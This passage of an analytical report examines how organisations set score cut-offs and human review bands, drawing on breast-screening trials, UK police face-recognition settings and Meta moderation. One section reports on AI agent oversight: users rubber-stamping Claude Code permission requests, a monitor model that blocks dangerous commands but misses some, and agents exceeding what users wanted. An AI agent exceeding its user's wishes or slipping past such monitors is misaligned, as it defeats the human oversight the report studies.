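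A cut-off of 0.60 would have caught both errors with 14 reviews, but nobody could have known that before seeing the answers. Even with no errors in 256 images, the true error rate could still be about 1.2%. The images were also clean. When the researchers added mild blur, noise and brightness changes, accuracy fell to 87.8%, and with stronger distortion it fell below 40%. A factory should calibrate the scores on its own photographs before choosing a cut-off, instead of switching from 0.90 to 0.60.

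### What each extra review prevents

Muric and Minton's rule picks the pair of cut-offs that gets the most decisions right without sending people more cases than they can review. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the band of scores sent to review widens outwards from 0.5 as people can review more cases, so the first reviews prevent the most errors. These are the figures for the set of scores with two equal clusters, again assuming that reviewers are always right.

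| Scores that people review | Share of cases reviewed | Errors prevented per 100 additional reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 14% | 26 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 51% | 14 |
| All | 100% | 6 |

Their working system for matching duplicate records, which produces far more confident scores, reaches this stage much sooner. Raising the share of pairs that people review from 3% to 5% adds at most about 0.005 to its estimated F1.

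Muric and Minton also report that the set with mostly low scores needs much more review to reach a given F1 than the set with mostly high scores. They attribute this to less confident predictions, but the two sets are mirror images, and a score of 0.05 is as confident as one of 0.95. Without review, the system would be wrong about 11.8% of the time on either set. F1 doesn't count correct rejections, so the same number of errors produces an F1 of about 0.82 when most cases deserve rejection and 0.91 when most deserve approval. An operator who set the review budget by F1 could hire more reviewers for one workload than for another with just as many mistakes.

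### Fixed cut-offs or a fixed review budget

With fixed cut-offs, the workload varies from day to day. With a fixed review budget, the workload stays the same and the cut-offs vary.

Suppose the 10,000 jobs are image tags, with the earlier cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.80. On a busy day, 1,500 of them have scores spread evenly between the cut-offs. If staff can review only 800, they should take those with scores from 0.34 to 0.66. The evaluator decides the other 700 alone and gets about 189 wrong. At 10 each, those errors cost 1,890, while reviewing the 700 jobs would have cost 1,400. The shortage of reviewers therefore costs the marketplace 490 that day.

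This calculation also shows how much an extra review is worth. Normally, reviewing a tag is worthwhile if it prevents at least 2 units of harm. On the busy day, a review at the edge of the narrower band prevents 3.4 units, so the marketplace should bring in temporary reviewers if they cost less than 3.4 per job.

If payment checks need the same staff, their cut-off should also fall, but by much less. When reviewers' time is worth 1.7 times its usual price, the cost rule lowers the approval cut-off from 0.80 to 0.66 for tags and from 0.98 to 0.966 for payment checks. A marketplace with one shared cut-off could not make most of the reduction in tags, where errors do little harm.

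A fixed budget treats workers less equally. A tag with a score of 0.30 gets a human review on a quiet day and an automatic rejection on a busy one, and the worker cannot know in advance which to expect. The marketplace could instead stay within the budget by leaving the rejection cut-off at 0.20 and lowering only the approval cut-off, to 0.52. This would avoid extra automatic rejections but double the cost of the shortage, from 490 to 980 a day.

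The budget should also be a maximum. On a day with only 500 jobs in the band, a rule that always fills 800 places would make staff review 300 more that the evaluator could decide more cheaply.

Letting a backlog build up is fairer than moving the cut-off if waiting does people little harm. The marketplace could hold payment checks until somebody is free, because approving a faulty one costs 200. For tags, it could let the approval cut-off fall to a published minimum on busy days. But staff may become less careful as they work through a long queue, so holding jobs may not keep the quality of review constant.

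### When reviewers miss errors

The cost rule has so far assumed that reviewers are always right. Suppose they miss a share *m* of bad jobs, whatever the score, and still recognise every good one. The average cost of reviewing a job is then

*v* + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *K*

The added term is the chance that the job is bad and the reviewer approves it, multiplied by the cost of a false approval. Comparing this with the costs of automatic approval and rejection gives new cut-offs:

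*a* = 1 − *v* / ((1 − *m*) × *K*)

*r* = (*v* + *m* × *K*) / (*L* + *m* × *K*)

For payment checks, with *K* = 200, *L* = 20 and *v* = 4, the results are:

| Bad checks that reviewers miss | Rejection cut-off | Approval cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.978 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.971 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.960 |
| More than 78% | No review band | No review band |

The approval cut-off should be lower when reviewers are worse, because each review costs the same but prevents less harm, so fewer jobs are worth reviewing. Customers are still worse off than they would be with careful reviewers. If staff miss more than 78% of bad checks, reviews cost more than they save at every score, and the evaluator might as well decide alone, with a single cut-off of about 0.91.

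The rejection cut-off changes far more. If reviewers miss 30% of bad checks, sending them a doubtful job is risky, because a mistaken approval costs ten times as much as a mistaken rejection. The rule would automatically reject a job with a score of 0.75, although three-quarters of such jobs are good. A marketplace that doesn't want to treat workers this way could have two people review each doubtful job and approve it only if both think it is good. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 9% of bad checks. Even if this doubles the cost of a review, the rejection cut-off falls to 0.68.

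To use these formulas, the marketplace has to know how often its reviewers miss faults. It can estimate this by adding some payment checks with known faults to the queue. If reviewers miss 15 out of 50, their true miss rate is probably between 19% and 44%.

### Whether reviewers get worse as the work piles up

If reviewers tire, sending them fewer cases could make the whole system safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files. A language model scored most of the actions for risk, and the simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

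| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan stresses that this pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. Zhang and Rosewarne (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, extend the idea with a system that accounts for how much work the reviewer has already done when deciding whether to pass on a case. On a benchmark that varies how quickly reviewers tire, it beat methods that assume constant human accuracy. Whether either result matters in practice depends on how quickly real reviewers become less accurate.

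Radiologists seem to get worse very slowly as they work through a batch of images. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* examined about 3 million readings of breast-screening images and estimated that radiologists detected 88.7% of cancers at the tenth position in a batch and 87.7% at the sixtieth. Turan's simulated reviewer with a capacity of 10 would be down to 20% by the sixtieth.

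In the raw figures, radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions and 3.8 after position 66. Missed cancers also became slightly less common later in the batch, though not significantly, which suggests that there were fewer cancers to find. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms as they went on. These results are reassuring about trained specialists doing their main job, but the next study suggests that they don't apply to everyone who checks an AI system's work.

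### Approval requests from AI agents

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs commands on their computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the request changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. If the marketplace's staff caught an equally small share of bad payment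 checks, the cost rule would end human review.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model checks the agent's commands and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

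This rule escalates a pattern of behaviour, whereas a review band escalates single cases with doubtful scores. It should produce few false alarms. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent that did nothing wrong would take about 5,000 actions to reach 20 blocks. But the rule does not catch a dangerous action that the model allows. The model allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

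Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. In the earlier post, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The study is good evidence that the model beats a typical person clicking through a long series of requests, but it doesn't show that the model beats a careful reviewer who sees only a few.

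Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed and 3% of its requests to run a command. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe. Frequent requests lead people to avoid review altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

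Reviewers may miss faults even when they pay attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed faults that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of tests designed to reveal a problem. The marketplace's reviewers could make the same mistake with payment software that runs smoothly but charges the wrong amount. A list of test purchases with the correct totals would help them.

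The cost rule makes it hard for reviewers to stay alert. Near the approval cut-off for payment checks, only two or three jobs in 100 are bad, so a reviewer who approves everything will seem right almost every time. Planting faults in some jobs would help distinguish careful reviewers from those who approve everything, and would give the careful ones something to find.

### Sharing out radiologists by risk score

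The best evidence on routing cases by score comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or more.

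In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported the first results, which covered 39,996 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 |

The other 306 women had no score and got the usual two readings. The software's scale should have given about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% got one, which saved the hospital about 1,100 second readings. In Scotland, by contrast, a preset cut-off would have led to the recall of nearly half of the women.

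*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the full trial of almost 106,000 women. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248) than in the group without AI (109,692). They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 per 1,000 in the other.

Detecting more cancers is a benefit only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more.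 But the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

The trial is strong evidence that a hospital can save work by giving more human attention to high scores, but weaker evidence for automatic decisions, because a radiologist read every examination. If the software had cleared women with scores of 1 to 7 by itself, radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of the readings they still had to do, but they would not have found six of the 244 cancers. The trial also took place at only one centre, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists.

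### When reviewers can see the AI's verdict

Reviewers who see a score may agree with it just because the AI gave it, a tendency known as automation bias. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores because they hoped to use this bias. They expected low scores to discourage false alarms and high scores to make radiologists look harder. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the scores did not seem to cause unnecessary recalls. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time. The trial had no group in which radiologists used the same routing without seeing the scores, so it can't separate the effect of seeing the scores from the effect of the routing.

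Radiologists were also willing to disagree with the AI in GEMINI, a study in which the software sent extra cases to a senior reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the software flagged 1,345 cases, and that readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. But the readers had good reason to be sceptical, because the software flagged more than 120 cases for each cancer found. A reviewer whose AI is right 97% of the time has much less practice in overruling it. The marketplace could avoid this problem by hiding the score until the reviewer reaches a verdict, as it does for random audits.

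### Using AI as the second reader

In another arrangement, the AI replaces one of the two radiologists, and a further review, called arbitration, settles disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated this with 275,900 past examinations from Britain and Hungary, using a version of Mia, the product in the Scottish study. Arbitration rose from 3.3% of cases to 12.3%, but total human workload fell by 30.0% to 44.8%.

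The size of the saving depends on how long an arbitration takes. For every 100 women, two radiologists do 200 readings and 3.3 arbitrations. With AI, one radiologist does 100 readings, and there are 12.3 arbitrations. In units of one ordinary reading, the workload is:

| Time for one arbitration | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as one reading | 203.3 | 112.3 | 44.8% |
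| Four readings | 213.2 | 149.2 | 30.0% |
| Five readings | 216.5 | 161.5 | 25.4% |

The simulation assumed that an arbitration takes as long as one to four readings. The last row assumes five, as in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took about 11 times as long as a reading, but arbitration may need senior staff, who are harder to find.

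Arbitration increased partly because the AI judged each case independently, whereas the second radiologist in the old system could look at the first one's opinion, which probably kept disagreements down. The AI also raised more false alarms than the first radiologist.

The simulation is weak on cancers that the radiologists originally missed. The AI flagged 111 women with interval cancers, but the simulated process recalled only 27 of them. When the AI disagreed with the first radiologist and no arbitration had taken place, the researchers used the second radiologist's original opinion as the final decision. A real arbitrator who knew about the AI's warning might have found more of these cancers, or might have dismissed the same cases again.

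During live use in GEMINI, about 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading, perhaps because reviewers can often dismiss a false alarm easily by looking at a woman's earlier scans. A stricter cut-off would have sent 896 cases to extra review instead of 1,345, and those reviews would have found 10 of the 11 cancers, about one for every 90 cases. The remaining 449 reviews found one cancer.

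## Who moves adjustable cut-offs, and in which direction

Whoever controls a cut-off hears more from some of the people it affects than from others. British police leaders and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have each raised and lowered cut-offs within a few years. Enough is known about these changes to tell who wanted them and who was affected by the resulting errors.

### A cut-off for possible suspects

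The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, a trained operator can search the database for similar faces. Cognitec's software lists the faces that score above a cut-off. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, says that the operator and then an investigating officer must look at any match, and that police must find other evidence before they act on it.

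This face search has a rejection cut-off but no approval cut-off, and people review only the faces that score above it. Lowering the cut-off gives them more faces to review, which is the cautious direction if they reliably dismiss wrong faces. If they don't, each wrong face added to the list is another innocent person who could become a suspect.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with still photographs of the 401 actors and cadets who also appear in the London footage, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. A search for someone who wasn't in the database counts as a false positive if it lists anyone.

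| Cut-off | Right face found, everyone | Right face found, Black men | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

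At a cut-off of 0.80, searches produced false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.70, the ratio fell to about five, but the difference between the two rates grew from 10 percentage points to 57. Anyone who judged fairness by the ratio alone would prefer 0.70, even though it produces far more false positives for both groups.

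A cut-off of 0.90 removed the false positives but created a different inequality. The software missed 17% of Black men who were in the database, compared with 1% of Asian men.

A cut-off of 0.85 looks better than either 0.80 or 0.90. If police ran 1,000 searches, half of them for people in the database, then on the laboratory's figures, raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 8 correct matches and prevent about 12 false positives. Raising it again to 0.90 would lose another 27 or 28 correct matches and prevent only one more false positive. At 0.85, the differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant, but there were only about eight false positives in total, so a larger test might well find significant differences.

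Real searches are harder than the ones in this test. The test photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, unlike many security camera images, and the real database is about 100 times as large as the test database. It also has a different mix of people from the test database, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. If the real database resembles the arrest figures the laboratory cites, it has about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database and over 400 times as many of white men. Wrong matches usually come from the same group as the person in the picture, so the test may understate false positives for white men much more than for Black women.

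### Raised and lowered within weeks

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British police forces, raised the cut-off in 2024 after learning of the laboratory's findings. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, according to the council's documents, the change greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC lowered the cut-off.

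The stricter cut-off lasted only weeks, but accounts of the dates differ. Wilding and Boffey write that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, that the NPCC then ordered the increase, and that it reversed the decision "the following month". Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, which says the NPCC told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the cut-off later that month. Both accounts can be right if the increase was ordered in October and reversed in November, but they conflict if "the following month" means October.

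### The case for lowering it again

The forces argued that the searches, "a once effective tactic", now "returned results of limited benefit", according to documents quoted by Wilding and Boffey. Police across the UK ran about 21,000 of these searches a month in 2024, so if the share returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, nearly 9,000 fewer searches a month would return one. Some of those searches could have identified a violent offender, or a missing or dead person.

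They could also point to the human checks. The Home Office says the software makes no decisions and that the checks were in place before anyone tested it for bias. According to the NPCC's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from these searches by November 2025.

But the fall from 56% to 14% is in possible matches, whether or not they were correct. In the laboratory, even raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, which is too few to explain such a large drop. One explanation, which would support the forces, is that real images are poorer and get lower scores, so the stricter cut-off discarded many correct matches. Another, which would support the critics, is that in a database of 19 million photographs, many of the lost results were strangers who happened to look similar.

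Police could have found out by repeating the searches from 500 solved cases at both settings, using cases in which they knew the suspect was in the database. That would have shown, to within about four percentage points, the share of correct matches lost. Repeating searches in which the first suspect turned out to be innocent would have helped to measure how often the system wrongly matched innocent people.

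Two years later, inspectors found that forces still "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from face searches and often lacked the records to work out how much the searches helped investigations, according to Biometric Update. The NPCC had therefore given up a measured reduction in bias, though nobody had measured the benefit of doing so.

Forces were also under pressure to search more after an earlier inspectorate report urged it and the NPCC welcomed the advice, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* describes. Police now make more than 300,000 requests a year. An organisation that wants more searches will find it hard to keep a setting at which 86% of them return nothing.

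### The case against

Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches also waste police time, which is a good reply to anyone who counts every possible match as a benefit.

The critics also object to the secrecy. The public learned of the test results in December 2025, more than a year after the reversal. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Police and crime commissioners, who hold forces to account, said the absence of known harm seemed "more by luck than design", according to Eastern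 Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off police were using. According to the Home Office's summary, the software finds the right face in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, that fits a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower and rules out 0.85. If so, at the setting police use, about one in ten or more searches for Black women who weren't in the test database produced a false positive. The Home Office describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

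Its long-term answer is a new algorithm, which it has bought and says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. This is better than any choice of cut-off for the old one, because it improves the scores themselves. But police were still testing the replacement when the inspectorate reported in November 2026, and Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, complained that they were still using the old algorithm "at biased settings".

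### What inspectors could not establish

According to Biometric Update, the inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. This is little reassurance, because many police forces kept poor records and a wrongly listed person may never learn why officers came to their door.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary more than 100 miles away in a town he had never visited. Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that he spent ten hours in a cell before officers showed him a picture of the suspect, another South Asian man, and laughed about how little they looked alike. He didn't learn that police had run a face search until he complained. The force, Thames Valley Police, wrote that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".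 It denied racial profiling, saying officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest.

Choudhury's score isn't public, so the letter doesn't prove that a stricter cut-off would have kept him off the list. It does show that human reviewers can approve a bad match, which is the failure that matters most here. The people checking the list had approved a match that other officers found laughable.

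The inspection found wider problems with these checks. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that officers relied too heavily on a match in a small number of cases. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not remember any face recognition training in the past year.

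Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. By the NPCC's figures, 12 forces in England and Wales had audited at least that share. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

The decision to lower the cut-off relied on these checks. If reviewers often approve wrong faces, the rejection cut-off should be higher under the cost rule, as it was for payment checks. The NPCC could have required better training and completed audits before forces returned to the lower setting. Instead, forces got the lower setting at once, and two years later the inspectorate was still asking for better training and oversight.

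### Live cameras

British police have moved towards stricter settings for live face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police used a cut-off of at least 0.60 until July 2024 and 0.64 after that, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64, and the Home Office has adopted it. These cut-offs are for a different product, so 0.64 here does not mean a laxer setting than 0.80 in the database.

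The change affects how to read the Metropolitan Police's results for 2024–25, which included ten false alerts. POST attributes them to a cut-off of 0.60, but most or all of them probably came after the force moved to 0.64.

There were only ten false alerts, but they fell unevenly across racial groups. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) reports that 80% of the people wrongly flagged in the force's report were Black, which would be eight of the ten. Even if half of all passers-by had been Black and everyone had been equally likely to trigger a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about one time in 18. The make-up of the watchlist could also explain some of the difference.

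Earlier tests of the live system at cut-offs of 0.60 to 0.62 produced eight false positives and showed no statistically significant bias. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told MPs that those tests were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". Eight false positives are also too few to rule out a moderate bias.

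South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its policy allows a lower setting only if the application gives "a full rationale". This creates a document that somebody can check later, but the policy sets no standard for the rationale, and no judge has to approve a lower setting. Essex Police, which uses another company's software, has published an explanation of its own cut-off.

A likely reason for the difference between live cameras and database searches is that false alerts on the street are much more visible. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says officers held him for 30 minutes after live cameras misidentified him, and he is suing the Metropolitan Police. If an operator wrongly lists somebody's custody photograph as a possible match, that person usually doesn't know and so can't complain.

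### Meta's changes in both directions

Meta's systems estimate the chance that a post or comment breaks the company's rules, and hide or remove it if that estimate is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful comments but also hides more harmless ones.

In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had lowered its cut-off for hiding comments from 80% to 40% in much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. Meta was responding to a surge of hateful comments. If the scores were calibrated, a comment that just reached the 25% cut-off had a 75% chance of being harmless.

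That could be a reasonable choice in an emergency, since hiding a comment is less serious than arresting someone. By the cost rule, with no human review, a cut-off of 25% means leaving up a harmful comment is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one. At 80%, hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving up a harmful one. Meta's managers had in effect changed the relative weight of the two errors by a factor of 12 for people in one place.

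The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered the issue in December 2023. One of its cases concerned an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike near al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Meta's systems removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. The Board found that the lower cut-offs had made Meta more likely to wrongly remove posts, including ones that could inform the world about the war.

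In January 2025, Meta announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that it would require a much higher confidence level before its systems took down a post. It said that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It would also stop searching automatically for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for not saying whether it had first studied their effect on human rights.

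Meta later reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic posts on Facebook rose from six or seven of every 10,000 views to about nine, and bullying and harassment rose slightly. Both errors moved in the expected direction, but the figures are Meta's own and can't isolate the effect of the cut-offs. Meta relaxed some of its rules at the same time, and fewer posts count as violations under laxer rules.

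### Whose errors count

| Change | Error that becomes more common | Who bears it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police database, stricter (2024) | Police miss a suspect | Victims of crime | Leaked or released documents, a year later |
| Police database, laxer (2024) | Police list the wrong person | People with custody photographs | The same documents |
| Metropolitan Police cameras, stricter (2024) | A wanted person walks past | Victims of crime | The force's own report |
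| Meta in the Middle East, more removals (2023) | Meta hides a harmless comment | Local users, especially Palestinians | A newspaper, the same month |
| Meta, fewer removals (2025) | Meta leaves up a harmful post | The people it targets | Meta's announcement |

In the database case, the person at risk from a false positive is somebody whose old custody photograph looks like the suspect in the picture. That person may never have committed a crime, and inspectors found that some of the photographs should already have been deleted. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the suspect loses nothing from a false positive.

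The laboratory also calculated who these people would be if the suspects in police searches had the same ethnic and gender mix as people under arrest. It used a cut-off of 0.70 and its own evenly mixed database.

| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrong faces ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
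| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women are about one in 100 of the suspects but one in 11 of the people wrongly ranked first. The real database contains many more white men, so the shares would be different with it, and probably less extreme.

None of these people took part in the decision to lower the cut-off. The police forces took part through the NPCC, and they felt the loss of possible matches within weeks. Victims of crime had no direct say either, but the forces shared their interest in finding suspects. Nobody in the discussion had a comparable interest in keeping innocent people off the list. The data protection regulator might have argued for those people if anyone had told it.

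Meta's 2023 change also mainly affected people with little influence over the company. In 2025, the users who had complained about mistaken removals included many American politicians and commentators, and Meta adopted much of their argument. Meta lowered the cut-off in 2023 and raised it in 2025, each time allowing more of the errors whose victims had less influence on the decision.

### Whether a fixed number would have done better

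A fixed cut-off would have stopped the forces from lobbying the NPCC, but also the NPCC from raising the cut-off in the first place. Police upgraded the database's software in 2021, three years before their leaders learned the laboratory's results. If they had fixed the cut-off in 2021, they would probably have chosen something close to the lower setting, and Black women would have faced about the same risk as they did after the reversal.

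Fixing the cut-off at the stricter setting in 2024 would have kept the bias low. It might also have lost police many correct matches, and nobody had checked how many. The best setting in the laboratory's table was in between, and trying it required an adjustable cut-off.

The NPCC was a named body with good evidence about bias, but it had no outside limit and could undo its decision without anyone else's approval. The reversal may also make the next increase harder to sustain because, as in the commitment argument, forces now know that complaints can bring the cut-off down within weeks.

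At Meta, a fixed cut-off of 80% would have protected Palestinian users from the change in 2023. But the company could then have responded to a sudden rise in hateful comments only by hiring reviewers or changing the software. An expiry date for the change and human review of appeals would have dealt with much of the harm to users like the one who posted the hospital video. In 2025, a fixed cut-off would have preserved an error rate that Meta considered too high.

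### The changes that nobody reports

These cases can't show how often organisations move cut-offs for bad reasons. They are public because somebody objected, leaked a document or wanted credit for the change. A bank has no reason to announce that it corrected a badly chosen cut-off, and a firm that relaxed one to save money has good reason to keep that private.

The selection also favours harms that victims can trace to the system. Choudhury could describe his arrest to a journalist. If a stricter cut-off lets a burglar go unidentified, the victim knows only that police didn't solve the crime. In policing, reported cases will therefore tend to make lax cut-offs look worse than strict ones. In content moderation, a user whose post is removed usually gets a notice, while someone who leaves Facebook because of abuse may never learn that a higher cut-off let it through.
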